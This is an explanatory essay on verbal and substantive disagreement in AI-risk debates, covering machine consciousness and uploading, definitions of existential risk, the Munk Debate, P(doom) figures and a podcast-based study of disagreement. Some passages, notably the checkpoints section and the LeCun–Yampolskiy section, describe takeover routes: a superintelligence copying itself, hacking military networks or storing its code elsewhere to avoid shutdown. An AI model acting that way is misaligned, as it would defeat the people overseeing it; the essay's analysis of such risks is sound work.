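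### The Great Singularity Debate

In 2010 the video site Bloggingheads.tv hosted "The Great Singularity Debate", a conversation between Yudkowsky and Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher and biologist. MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013) says that they tried to examine the assumptions behind a technological singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence. Yudkowsky began with three definitions of "singularity", but the two had more trouble with "intelligence", "simulation" and "consciousness".

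Yudkowsky counted a machine as intelligent if it could solve problems across a wide enough range of fields, so a machine that did this could not have "merely simulated" intelligence. Pigliucci thought that a machine might simulate intelligence without having it. He moved quickly from intelligence to consciousness, which accompanies the only intelligence we know of, in humans and some other animals. But he doesn't seem to have named any problem that the machine would fail to solve. *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013), a blog post that quotes part of the conversation, interprets him as agnostic about whether a computer could behave like a brain. If so, he and Yudkowsky were not making opposite predictions about intelligence.

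Pigliucci's main argument was an analogy with photosynthesis. A computer can simulate every chemical reaction involved, he said, but it will not produce any sugar, because photosynthesis depends on particular chemicals as well as on its logical structure. Yudkowsky replied that minds are more like arithmetic, where the simulation is as good as the original, since a program that simulates a pocket calculator really does add numbers.

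Both examples are correct, which shows that "simulation" is too vague a word for this argument. Chalmers sorts them by asking whether a property depends only on how a system's parts affect one another. Being a computer does, so a simulated computer is a computer, but being wet doesn't, so a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. Solving problems is like being a computer in this respect, so photosynthesis is a poor analogy for intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense. He and Pigliucci disagreed about whether consciousness also depends only on how the parts affect one another, and neither analogy settles that question.

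The photosynthesis post tries to settle the question by arguing that the brain's job is to process information, so an electronic replacement could do without the brain's chemicals. When a reader objected that this was only an assertion, the writer replied with a twelve-step argument that starts from the computability of physical laws. It ends by claiming that evolution would not have needed consciousness if brains could work without it, so brains probably can't. Another reader pointed out that evolution also produces side effects, and the writer conceded that the argument wasn't ironclad.

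Yudkowsky had also used a thought experiment that the LessWrong post *Consciousness of simulations and uploads* spells out. A computer simulates a woman called Simone atom by atom, and someone asks the simulation whether it is conscious. It follows the same physics as her brain, so it says yes, as she would. The post's author had always believed that answer, but then imagined doing the same calculation by hand, with pencils, paper and an enormous amount of time. The answer would still be yes, yet the author could not accept that "graphite squiggles" had created a mind. One reader replied that blobs of protein passing electrical impulses around sound no more promising. The author later admitted in a note that the post was essentially an argument from incredulity.

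Everyone who accepts the set-up expects Simone to say yes, so they have no observation to argue about at the second step of the three-step test. But the third step is to check whether people would act differently, and here they would. A woman deciding whether to let a machine scan and destroy her brain has a strong reason to care whether the program that wakes up will feel anything. Pigliucci and Yudkowsky held opposed views about consciousness, although they talked past each other about intelligence.

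Pigliucci made a fuller case in 2014, in a chapter of the book that contains Chalmers's excerpt. According to a review published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argues that neurons have to grow, form synapses and respond to chemical signals, and that not just any material can do this. He says it is an "exclusively empirical question" whether silicon neurons would work as well as carbon ones. This is mainly an objection to the first claim. If silicon neurons fall short, the program won't behave like the person, and her friends will notice. The photosynthesis argument is against the second claim, and would apply even if the program behaved exactly like her. Because Pigliucci uses both arguments, it is hard to tell what evidence would change his mind. An experiment with silicon neurons could answer his objection to the first claim without affecting the photosynthesis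 argument.

The reviewer also finds the word "computation" ambiguous. Pigliucci points out that the Church–Turing thesis, a basic principle of computer science, does not establish that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can. The reviewer answers that someone who calls the mind computational may mean only that some kind of machinery, not necessarily a standard digital computer, could process the same information. But the reviewer thinks Pigliucci is right that nobody knows which of the brain's many chemical mechanisms a working copy would need. Engineers can build artificial hearts because they can observe everything they need to know about what a heart does from outside, which isn't true of consciousness.

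Pigliucci (2013) also rejected the singularity itself, calling it and related ideas "borderline pseudoscience" in *LessWrong on morality and logic*. His doubts about consciousness don't support that verdict. As one reader of the photosynthesis post pointed out, a computer that could do whatever a brain does could also design AI systems, whether or not it felt anything.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

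Chalmers wrote his 2010 paper to get philosophers to take the singularity seriously. *The Singularity*, his later reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, restates its main argument in three premises: there will be human-level AI within centuries, AI above human level within decades of that, and, within decades more, AI as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond mice. Each premise allows for exceptions, such as a catastrophe or a decision to stop. Pigliucci also criticised the 2010 paper, but the blog post *The Singularity, Again* accuses him of attacking an argument from computing speed that Chalmers hadn't made.

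The part of the paper on uploading assumes the first of the three claims about uploading and argues for the second. Suppose tiny machines replace a person's neurons one at a time with circuits that respond to every input just as the neurons did. Since each new part does the work of the old one, the person behaves throughout as she would have done anyway, and she keeps saying that she is conscious. Chalmers considers three things that might happen to her experience:

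- It might vanish suddenly when a machine replaces one particular part. But the machines could replace that part in ten smaller steps, and then replace the crucial step in ten smaller ones. Either her experience turns out to fade after all, or it depends on a single neuron or something even smaller, which Chalmers thinks extremely unlikely.
- It might fade gradually. At some stage she would then see in black and white, for example, while sincerely describing the colours of a sunset. She would be conscious but badly wrong about her own experience.
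- It might stay as it was, which Chalmers considers by far the most plausible.

If consciousness remains as silicon parts replace neurons, a complete replacement will be conscious, and so will a good enough program. This argument relies on the alternatives seeming strange, and Chalmers grants that they remain logically possible. Pigliucci's best reply would be to challenge the assumption that a silicon part can do everything a neuron does.

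Daniel Dennett liked the argument but wondered why it didn't persuade Chalmers that the physical facts fully explain consciousness. Chalmers answered that it shows only that neurons and silicon are on a par. If we can't explain why a brain's activity comes with experience, we can't explain it for the silicon version either, and the argument doesn't help us explain it in either case.

The third claim is harder, and Chalmers gives an argument on each side. Suppose a scan leaves Dave's brain unharmed, so there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and should keep his house and his friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the original brain is alive, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could turn him into Dave.

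Suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain every month. After one month he is surely still Dave, and the patient after two months is the same person as the patient after one. If this holds at every step, the patient after a hundred months, who has no neurons left, is Dave. The surgeons could do the same work in hours, minutes, or seconds, and there is no obvious speed at which it would start to kill him. At the limit, they would replace the whole brain at once, as a destructive scan does.

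Both arguments look sound, but their conclusions contradict each other. Chalmers leans towards thinking that Dave survives a destructive scan, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to have one. He would be happy to upload gradually. Pigliucci repeats the first argument in his 2014 chapter and concludes that destructive uploading is suicide. The IEET review objects that Pigliucci adds nothing to Chalmers's version and ignores gradual replacement.

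Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider's commentary on the 2010 paper shows how a real disagreement can include a misunderstanding. According to Chalmers, they doubt that anyone can survive uploading, because a destructive scan might move a person from Australia to the United States without passing through any place in between, and objects don't behave like that. Chalmers replies that a university can move from one town to another by decree. This reply is weak because people may well decide by convention what counts as the same university, and whether they can do that for a person is part of the dispute.

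Corabi and Schneider also object to gradual uploading, arguing that there must be a dramatic moment when the host computer assembles the data and the copy comes into existence. Chalmers suspects that they have a different procedure in mind. In his version, the circuits stay connected to the remaining neurons throughout, so the patient goes from 99% biological to 98% and so on, with no such moment. If he is right, this part of the dispute was verbal.

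Barry Dainton, another commentator, holds that a person survives as long as the same stream of consciousness continues or could continue. Gradual replacement keeps the stream going, but a destructive scan cuts it off.

| | Gradual replacement | Destructive scan |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Reasonably confident that the person survives | Unsure, leaning towards survival |
| Dainton | The person survives | The person dies |
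| Corabi and Schneider | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Pigliucci | Not discussed in his chapter | The person dies |

Professional philosophers are just as divided. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 of them about a teletransporter, which destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards calling it survival, and 31% towards calling it death. Those who thought identity depends on psychology favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while those who thought it depends on biology favoured death by 70% to 12%. They all knew what the machine does to the body, so different beliefs about that can't explain the split, but they could still have been disagreeing over how to describe it.

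### Questions that may be empty

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), on which Chalmers's discussion draws heavily, that some questions about identity have no answer to find. One of his examples is a club that meets for several years and then stops. Later, some people start a club with the same name and rules. Have they revived the old club or founded a new one just like it? We might know everything that happened and still be unable to answer. Parfit called such a question empty because its possible answers are different descriptions of the same events.

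Parfit thought that questions about personal identity could be empty too. He thought that what matters in survival is a relation he called R. Roughly, R holds when a later person's memories, intentions and character continue an earlier person's and have the right kind of cause. Unlike identity, R can hold between one person and two later ones. If surgeons put each half of a person's brain into a different body and both halves worked, R would hold between the original person and each of the two resulting people, though she could not be identical to both.

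If Parfit is right, the two arguments about Dave conflict only because they assume that "Is DigiDave Dave?" has a hidden answer. We already know that DigiDave remembers Dave's childhood and runs on a computer, and that BioDave is still alive. If a court had to decide who owns the house, it would be deciding how the law should use the name "Dave". Plunkett and Sundell think this sort of verbal question is worth arguing about.

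If carpenters gradually replace every plank of a ship, Chalmers finds it natural to treat the question of whether it is still the same ship as verbal, but questions of personal survival seem deeper to him. In his reply to the commentaries, he says a deep answer would require a basic fact about who is who that doesn't reduce to facts about memory, matter or streams of consciousness. He doubts that such facts exist. But without them, he can't see why continuity of any kind should give someone a special reason to care about a future person, and he finds it impossible to stop caring.

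The same treatment doesn't extend easily to consciousness. A question about identity is empty, in Parfit's sense, only after we know everything else about the case, including what each person feels. Suppose somebody crushes DigiDave's robot hand and he screams. Parfit needs to know whether it hurts before he can say that nothing remains to find out. For Chalmers that fact is bedrock, and agreeing to use "pain" for any state that causes screaming would not change whether DigiDave suffers. Someone who follows Dennett will say that the question about pain is empty too, once we know everything the hand's sensors do to the rest of the system. Two people can therefore agree that the third claim about uploading is partly verbal and still disagree about the second.

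### Which arguments about risk need consciousness?

Arguments about what AI will be able to do, and whether people can control it, need at most the first claim. Chalmers's main reason for expecting human-level AI is that the brain is a machine and that engineers will eventually be able to emulate it. The emulation only has to behave like a brain, whether or not it feels anything. Susan Greenfield objected in the symposium that intelligence requires understanding as well as information-processing. Chalmers replied that his argument would still work if she replaced "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout. For a similar reason, Searle's doubts about machine motives did not undermine Bostrom's argument about machines that remove obstacles.

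Consciousness has much more to do with whether an outcome would be bad. Chalmers mentions, as a logical possibility, that gradual uploading might turn everyone into zombies, beings who behave as people do but have no experience. Suppose that everyone uploads over the next two centuries and that Pigliucci is right about biology. The economy grows and the uploads say they are glad to be alive, but they feel nothing. If Yudkowsky is right instead, they do feel glad. Nobody could tell which future had come true, because the two look identical, but to anyone who thinks a good life requires experience, the one without it is about as bad as extinction.

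Chalmers expects most people to decide without waiting for philosophers. He says that once their friends and relatives have had part of their brains replaced and are behaving normally, few will seriously believe that these people lack consciousness. This forecast is very plausible. But people would be just as convinced if the biological theorists were right, so their conviction would not be evidence that uploading was safe.

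### Would it be a loss if AIs replaced us?

Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that AIs or AI-augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he gave four reasons: no single authority can decide for everyone how to run the world, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Patel said he agreed with all four reasons and with the conclusion.

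They still disagreed about how to feel about it. Sutton encouraged people to think positively, saying that we could choose to regard the AIs as our offspring and take pride in what they achieve, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel answered that kinship was not enough. He pointed out that Nazis were human, and that we would be very worried about handing power to the next generation if we learned that they would be Nazis.

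Sutton and Patel would still have disagreed if they had settled whether AIs count as "offspring", because their views can be stated without the word. Sutton thinks it can be good for more capable beings to take over the future from the people who designed them. Patel thinks that depends on what those beings would do with their power, and that people don't yet understand them well enough to be comfortable. Because they shared the forecast, their dispute was mostly about values, though Patel's worry also depends on the factual question of how the successors would behave.

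Some people would also care whether the successors are conscious. Suppose the successors are brilliant and peaceful but feel nothing. Someone who values only experience will count the succession as a total loss, while someone who values knowledge for its own sake may not mind. If the successors are conscious and happy, the first person may welcome them, but a third, who cares most about the people alive now and their children, will still object. So machine consciousness is a crux for the first person but not for the third. If the successors are uploads of existing people, someone who accepts the third claim about uploading will say that nobody has been replaced. Patel's worry would apply in every case, since even an upload of someone we know could abuse newly gained power.

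## Do the two sides mean the same thing by existential risk and doom?

Suppose that AIs succeed humanity, as Sutton expects, and that they do it peacefully, without killing anyone. They run the world, and people live comfortably but can never take back control. Some writers would call this an existential catastrophe and others would not, because they use the term for different outcomes.

The narrowest definition of an existential catastrophe is human extinction. A broader definition adds a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The broadest adds any permanent loss of humanity's potential, so the philosopher Toby Ord also counts inescapable dystopias. Nick Bostrom's version refers to Earth-originating intelligent life instead of humanity, so human extinction might not count if digital successors flourished. Writers use "catastrophic" even more loosely, some for any disaster that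 kills a very large number of people and others as a synonym for "existential".

| Outcome | Extinction only | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | Permanent loss of potential | "Catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A virus designed with AI kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The virus kills most people, and the survivors never rebuild | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AIs keep people comfortable but powerless for ever | No | No | Yes | Depends on the writer |
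| The virus kills 800 million people, and the world recovers | No | No | No | Usually |

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that people on both sides mix these terms. Among the critics, Joy Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence, and Aidan Gomez uses "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. Among the advocates, Yoshua Bengio appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use both "catastrophic" and "existential" without explaining the difference.

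Swoboda and colleagues propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction, because that is what most people in the current debate discuss. This definition would leave few borderline cases, but it might leave out what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative existential risk. In this kind of risk, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken institutions until a shock they could once have absorbed brings them down. Kasirzadeh distinguishes this from decisive existential risk, which comes from a sudden event, such as a superintelligence seizing control.

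Kasirzadeh distinguishes catastrophes by how they happen, and a slow decline could still end in extinction. But it seems much more likely to leave a poor and badly governed world than to kill everyone, so people who adopt the narrow definition will tend to ignore it. Swoboda and colleagues mention a slow-moving disaster of this kind, but as part of an argument that society should worry less about superintelligence. One writer can therefore count a scenario as an existential risk while another uses it as a reason to be skeptical about existential risk.

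### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, before an audience in Toronto. The motion, according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The motion could mean that it is possible for AI to cause an existential catastrophe, or that AI is likely enough to cause one that people should worry.

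Each side chose the reading of its claim that was easier to defend. The forum post *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Tegmark as saying, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", and LeCun as saying that "the risk is negligible". LeCun compared the danger to that of an asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in a hundred million (von Wendt 2023, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*). Both claims could be true, since a risk of that size is not zero, but most people would call it negligible.

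The two men disagreed far more than these sentences suggest. Von Wendt, who supported the motion, understood Tegmark to put the risk above 10%, which is at least ten million times the figure for the asteroid. Tegmark was defending a much weaker claim than the one he believed.

The debaters also had different outcomes in mind. The Hub, a Canadian news site, published interviews that the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, recorded with all four before the debate. Griffiths described an existential risk as one that would end human civilisation or knock it permanently off course. Mitchell spoke of "something that's going to essentially kill off all of humanity". Tegmark also feared extinction, but in one of his three routes to it, companies, armies and governments run by AI would outcompete the rest until people no longer controlled their own future. He called losing control the first step towards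 extinction. Under Griffiths's definition, losing control might count as an existential catastrophe even without extinction. His definition is also evidence against the claim by Swoboda and colleagues that people mostly mean extinction.

Mitchell would probably have opposed the motion on either definition. When Griffiths asked about a gradual loss of human agency, she said she didn't believe it would happen, because AI would not become capable and autonomous enough in the near future. She and Tegmark therefore disagree about how capable and autonomous AI will become. Griffiths also asked whether AI might be the last straw for a world already under strain, which is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. Mitchell thought that AI could magnify disinformation and bias and perhaps disrupt economies, but that society's many layers of institutions would protect it against "any sudden shock". This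 doesn't fully answer Griffiths, because accumulating harms would weaken those institutions.

The motion didn't specify a date either. Mitchell told Griffiths that she couldn't possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years, and her case was about the foreseeable future. In his post *Munk AI debate*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), an advocate, complained that all four debaters kept drifting into arguments about when dangerous AI would arrive. He pointed out that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat.

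Byrnes also noticed ambiguity about whether to count people's future efforts to prevent the catastrophe. LeCun argued that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark argued that people had to acknowledge the risk in order to solve it. On stage, Bengio told LeCun that proposing solutions "means that there is a problem that needs to be fixed". Byrnes compared this disagreement to how people see fires, which seldom spread through cities because fire departments and building codes stop them. An outside observer can say such fires are not a big problem, but the fire chief has to think about them constantly.

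Byrnes doubts that this explains much of the disagreement. He thinks LeCun considers AI safety so easy that it needs no special effort, much as nobody needs a law to stop all of humanity from jumping off a cliff at once. But LeCun told The Hub that AI safety would be a "difficult, arduous engineering project", like making jet engines reliable, which suggests that he thinks the work is hard but is confident it can be done.

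LeCun's confidence also depended on his view that language models wouldn't reach human level. He told Griffiths that they were "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if enlarging them produced human-level AI. He didn't expect that to happen, and he bet that such models would disappear within five years. They haven't so far. He said he wasn't worried because he had a potential solution, though he admitted that he and his colleagues hadn't built it and didn't know whether it worked. Anyone who thinks language models will reach human level can agree with everything LeCun said about their safety and still be alarmed.

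Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers asked for votes by email. The first reported result was 61% to 39%, but a reader of von Wendt's post later found 64% to 36% on the debate's web page. Munk Debates records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Von Wendt didn't know how many people had replied, so the swing may have occurred only because a different group voted. Even a perfect count would be hard to interpret, because a listener who put the chance of extinction at one in a million could have voted for the motion on Tegmark's reading and against it on LeCun's.

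The forum post suggests debating whether to slow down AI research instead. That question would be clearer, but people who agree about the danger can still favour different policies. Byrnes puts the chance of human extinction from AI within thirty years above 50%, yet he weakly opposed a ban on training very large models. To focus the debate on the forecast itself, the organisers could have chosen a motion such as "There is at least a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100."

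### Would people stop in time?

LeCun also told The Hub that if AI turns out to be impossible to make safe, "we're just not going to build it". Swoboda and colleagues examine this as the checkpoints argument, which holds that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. They could decline to build it, withhold the electricity and computer chips it would depend on, deny it access to the weapons it would need, or switch it off.

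Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail. A superintelligence would be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could make money on the markets, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers before anyone could switch it off. They think deciding not to build it is more promising, but doubt people would recognise the danger in time or agree to stop. No leading lab joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

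The doubts about recognising the danger and agreeing to stop are well founded, but the reply about the later checkpoints relies heavily on the definition of "superintelligence". If the word means a system that plans better than everyone else, then almost by definition it can outwit whoever tries to switch it off. LeCun expects many weaker systems to come first, which people can study and turn off while they learn to build safer ones. The definition doesn't refute that forecast about takeoff.

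Another popular argument is that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, so society should work on those failings and needn't spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues answer that several groups of researchers might create a danger together even if none of them was careless. A defender could call their lack of coordination a failing too, but the claim becomes trivial if every bad result counts as a human failing. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that finding out which failings matter most may require studying the takeover scenarios. They seem right to conclude that tackling human failings would reduce many serious risks but wouldn't make research on takeover scenarios unnecessary.

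### One person, twelve probabilities

P(doom) is a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, and people often repeat the number without saying what it refers to. Von Wendt's summary of the Munk Debate first gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10–50%. Bengio wrote in to explain that the figure was the probability of superhuman AI, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

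A person can also have many accurate answers to the question. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build superhuman AI by 2050, and an 80% chance by 2100. If someone does, she expects one of four outcomes almost immediately: everyone dies (5%), people survive but permanently lose control (10%), a disaster kills at least a tenth of humanity but the world recovers (15%), or all goes well (70%). She expects no such disasters from weaker AI. She would give much higher figures for disaster if safety research stopped, but she thinks that is unlikely.

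| Nadia's probability | Extinction | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Any of the three disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| By 2100 | 4% | 12% | 24% |
| If someone builds superhuman AI | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| If someone builds it after safety research has stopped | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The figures in the first two rows are those in the third multiplied by 50% and 80%. Nadia could tell one journalist 2.5% and another 60% without changing her mind, and readers might think the figures came from two people on opposite sides. Before comparing two people's figures, we need to know which outcome, date and conditions each has in mind, especially since defining the outcome more broadly or extending the time horizon shrinks the gap between skeptics and advocates.

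### What a single number hides

Even a probability with a clear outcome and date doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) uses a six-sided die to illustrate the problem. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. If someone asks for the probability of rolling a star, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence in favour, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so what Lohn calls Plausibility is 4/6.

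An expert's view of catastrophe can be divided in the same way into evidence for it, evidence against it and ignorance, which add up to 1. Plausibility is everything except the evidence against. Lohn shows that an expert who says "25%" could mean very different things:

| What the expert may mean by 25% | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know what I need to know, and catastrophe is unlikely" | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
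| "I know almost nothing" | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| "That is how strong the evidence for it is" | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

In the first two rows, Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it. In the second row, that is 0.001 ÷ 0.004, or 25%. Other rules are possible, and if the expert who knows almost nothing split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the answer would be about 50%.

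Lohn applies this to a study in which a group of skeptics gave a probability of 0.1% and a "concerned" group gave 25%. Lohn describes the outcome as existential catastrophe in one place and extinction in another, which shows how easily the terms are confused. Lohn thinks the groups' reasons suggest that they disagreed about the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, though it is mathematically possible that they agreed on that and differed only over the evidence against it and how much is unknown. The concerned group was impressed by cases in which more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, and the skeptics by how slowly sweeping changes tend to happen.

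The result of combining experts' figures also depends on what the experts mean by them. Suppose two experts say 15% and 20%, and each has independent evidence. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, neither expert has evidence against catastrophe, and the combined evidence for it is 1 − (0.85 × 0.8), or 32%. If the remainders represent evidence against catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on its absence with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. One standard rule discards the cases where they conflict, which leaves 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.68), or about 4%. AI experts read many of the same papers, so their evidence is seldom independent. When experts share evidence, Lohn suggests a method that works more like an average.

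Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. The answers will still be guesses, as Lohn admits, and perhaps worse ones, because forecasters have had more practice with probabilities. But they would help show what people disagree about. If two advisers both say 10%, and one has plenty of evidence while the other has almost none, the second has a much better reason to recommend more research before deciding.

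### Does existential risk distract from present harms?

In both her opening and closing statements at the Munk Debate, Mitchell argued that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harms AI is already causing, such as misinformation and bias. Agreeing on what "existential risk" means would not settle that dispute. Two people could agree that "existential" means extinction and that the chance of it by 2100 is 1%, and still disagree about whether a government should spend its next million dollars preventing extinction or preventing biased hiring software.

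Byrnes objected that, by this logic, everything distracts from everything else, so climate change distracts from obesity. He also said Mitchell was assuming the motion was false instead of arguing against it. If AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within fifty years, it deserves attention even if it distracts from other serious problems. One reader replied that people have to set priorities, and imagined a government spending billions to rescue one man from Mars while neglecting much more cost-effective causes. Byrnes accepted that there are trade-offs, but said the crux is whether the probability is more like 10% or "1-in-a-gazillion".

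He is right that either of those figures would settle most people's priorities. But for someone who puts the chance at 1%, the choice also depends on whether more money would reduce the danger, and on how to weigh an uncertain future disaster against harm to people now. Those are partly questions of value. Byrnes later suggested that status is involved too, since promoting a cause raises the standing of those associated with it, and not every group can gain standing at once. If so, people who argue over calling AI an "existential" threat are partly arguing over whose concerns should come first.

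Whether talk of existential risk has drawn attention away from present harms is a factual question. Swoboda and colleagues consider four ways it might do so: by attracting investment and hype, by giving technology executives too much influence over policy, by letting companies steer discussion towards the future, and by leading politicians to legislate for future AI instead of today's. They find little evidence for any of them. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Searches for AI ethics topics had held steady or grown, and AI ethics organisations were still receiving funding.

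The California example is good evidence that politicians had not forgotten present harms. (One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but anyone can check the bills.) The figures on searches and funding are weaker evidence, because attention to present harms could have grown, but by less than it would have without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that some trade-offs may be real. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data may help the people a chatbot would otherwise insult, but do little to prevent an AI from taking control.

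## How much of the disagreement is verbal when it is measured?

The exchanges examined so far are famous, and people may remember them partly because the participants talked past each other, so they don't show how common misunderstanding is in the wider argument. Measuring that requires collecting many arguments and sorting the disagreements by kind. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) did this in *Why They Disagree*, using the Lex Fridman Podcast, where guests talk for two or three hours at a time.

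The study covers episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except two that were unavailable. Language models summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and its effects on people, then extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. They labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement, the five things the managers in the payroll example could disagree about. At each stage, DeepSeek and Claude worked separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source and made the final decision. This process produced 1,943 conclusions, most with four to seven premises.

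Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists on existential risk, jobs and human relationships. (They call the risk to relationships "S-risk", which other writers use for the risk of suffering on an enormous scale.) For existential risk, they paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions with each of 106 pessimistic ones. They excluded 40 pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person, leaving 9,182.

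The models classified a pair as a disagreement only if one person could not hold both conclusions. By this test, the conclusions contradicted each other in 82.0% of the pairs on existential risk, compared with 36.9% on jobs and 25.7% on relationships. For example, an optimist might say that AI companions comfort isolated people, and a pessimist might say that companies can use the same companions to manipulate those people, but both could be right.

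In the pairs that conflicted, the models looked for "divergences", which are incompatible claims about the same proposition, one from each speaker. They classed a divergence as a root if it didn't depend on any other, and as derivative if it would disappear once the speakers settled a root. The table gives each kind's average share of the roots and, for existential risk, its share of all the premises.

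| Kind of claim | Premises, existential risk | Roots, existential risk | Roots, jobs | Roots, relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

On existential risk, causes and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the roots of disagreement, and definitions for only 4%. Guests stated many more facts than forecasts, but they clashed more often over forecasts. The claim in the paper's summary that opposing sides "rarely divide over current facts" is too strong, because facts account for nearly a fifth of the roots. Definitions account for a larger share in the debate about relationships, where guests disagree about what counts as a genuine relationship. But that result is based on 36 optimistic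 and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the difference could be due to chance.

The paper's main example shows why it would be a mistake to conclude that 4% of the argument about existential risk is verbal.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun appeared in episode 416, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people will not be able to control superintelligence, appeared in episode 431. In the models' extractions, LeCun concludes that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and that people can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, any more than anyone can build a perpetual motion machine.

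The models found seven divergences between them, of which three were roots:

- **Forecast:** LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, through systems that are each a little smarter than the last. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving, to start modifying themselves, and to come into contact with malicious people.
- **Causal:** LeCun says that if some AIs go rogue, people can use good ones against them. Yampolskiy says that existential risks allow no second chance.
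- **Factual:** LeCun says that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Yampolskiy's opposing premise is again that there is no second chance.

The models classified the other four as consequences of the forecast. For instance, LeCun says better AI will be more controllable, just as better jet engines are safer. Yampolskiy says a system that can modify itself could store parts of its code elsewhere, so no guarantee about it would hold. He also says guaranteeing safety would require writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

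Koçak and colleagues conclude that both men consider extinction unacceptable and that their disagreement reduces to three researchable questions.

However, one person could believe both LeCun's conclusion that people can keep the risk low and Yampolskiy's that they can't reduce it to zero for ever. Engineers can't guarantee that a jet engine will never fail, but they manage the risk well enough for people to fly. By the paper's own test, then, the two conclusions arguably shouldn't have counted as a contradiction. Max Tegmark and LeCun talked past each other in the same way at the Munk Debate, when Tegmark said that the risk was not zero and LeCun said that it was negligible.

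The roots have the same weakness. Superintelligence could emerge gradually and then start modifying itself, so both forecasts could come true. The models labelled Yampolskiy's premise about second chances as factual, but it is nearly true by definition, because most definitions of an existential catastrophe require it to be permanent. LeCun could accept the premise and still say that good AIs would stop the rogue ones before a catastrophe. The causal and factual roots are also probably not independent, since Yampolskiy's side of both is that one premise.

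Even without the words "control", "manageable" and "safe", Yampolskiy and LeCun still disagree enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites posts in which Yampolskiy puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99% and LeCun puts it below 1%. Their dispute is partly verbal, but the models labelled none of the seven divergences as definitional.

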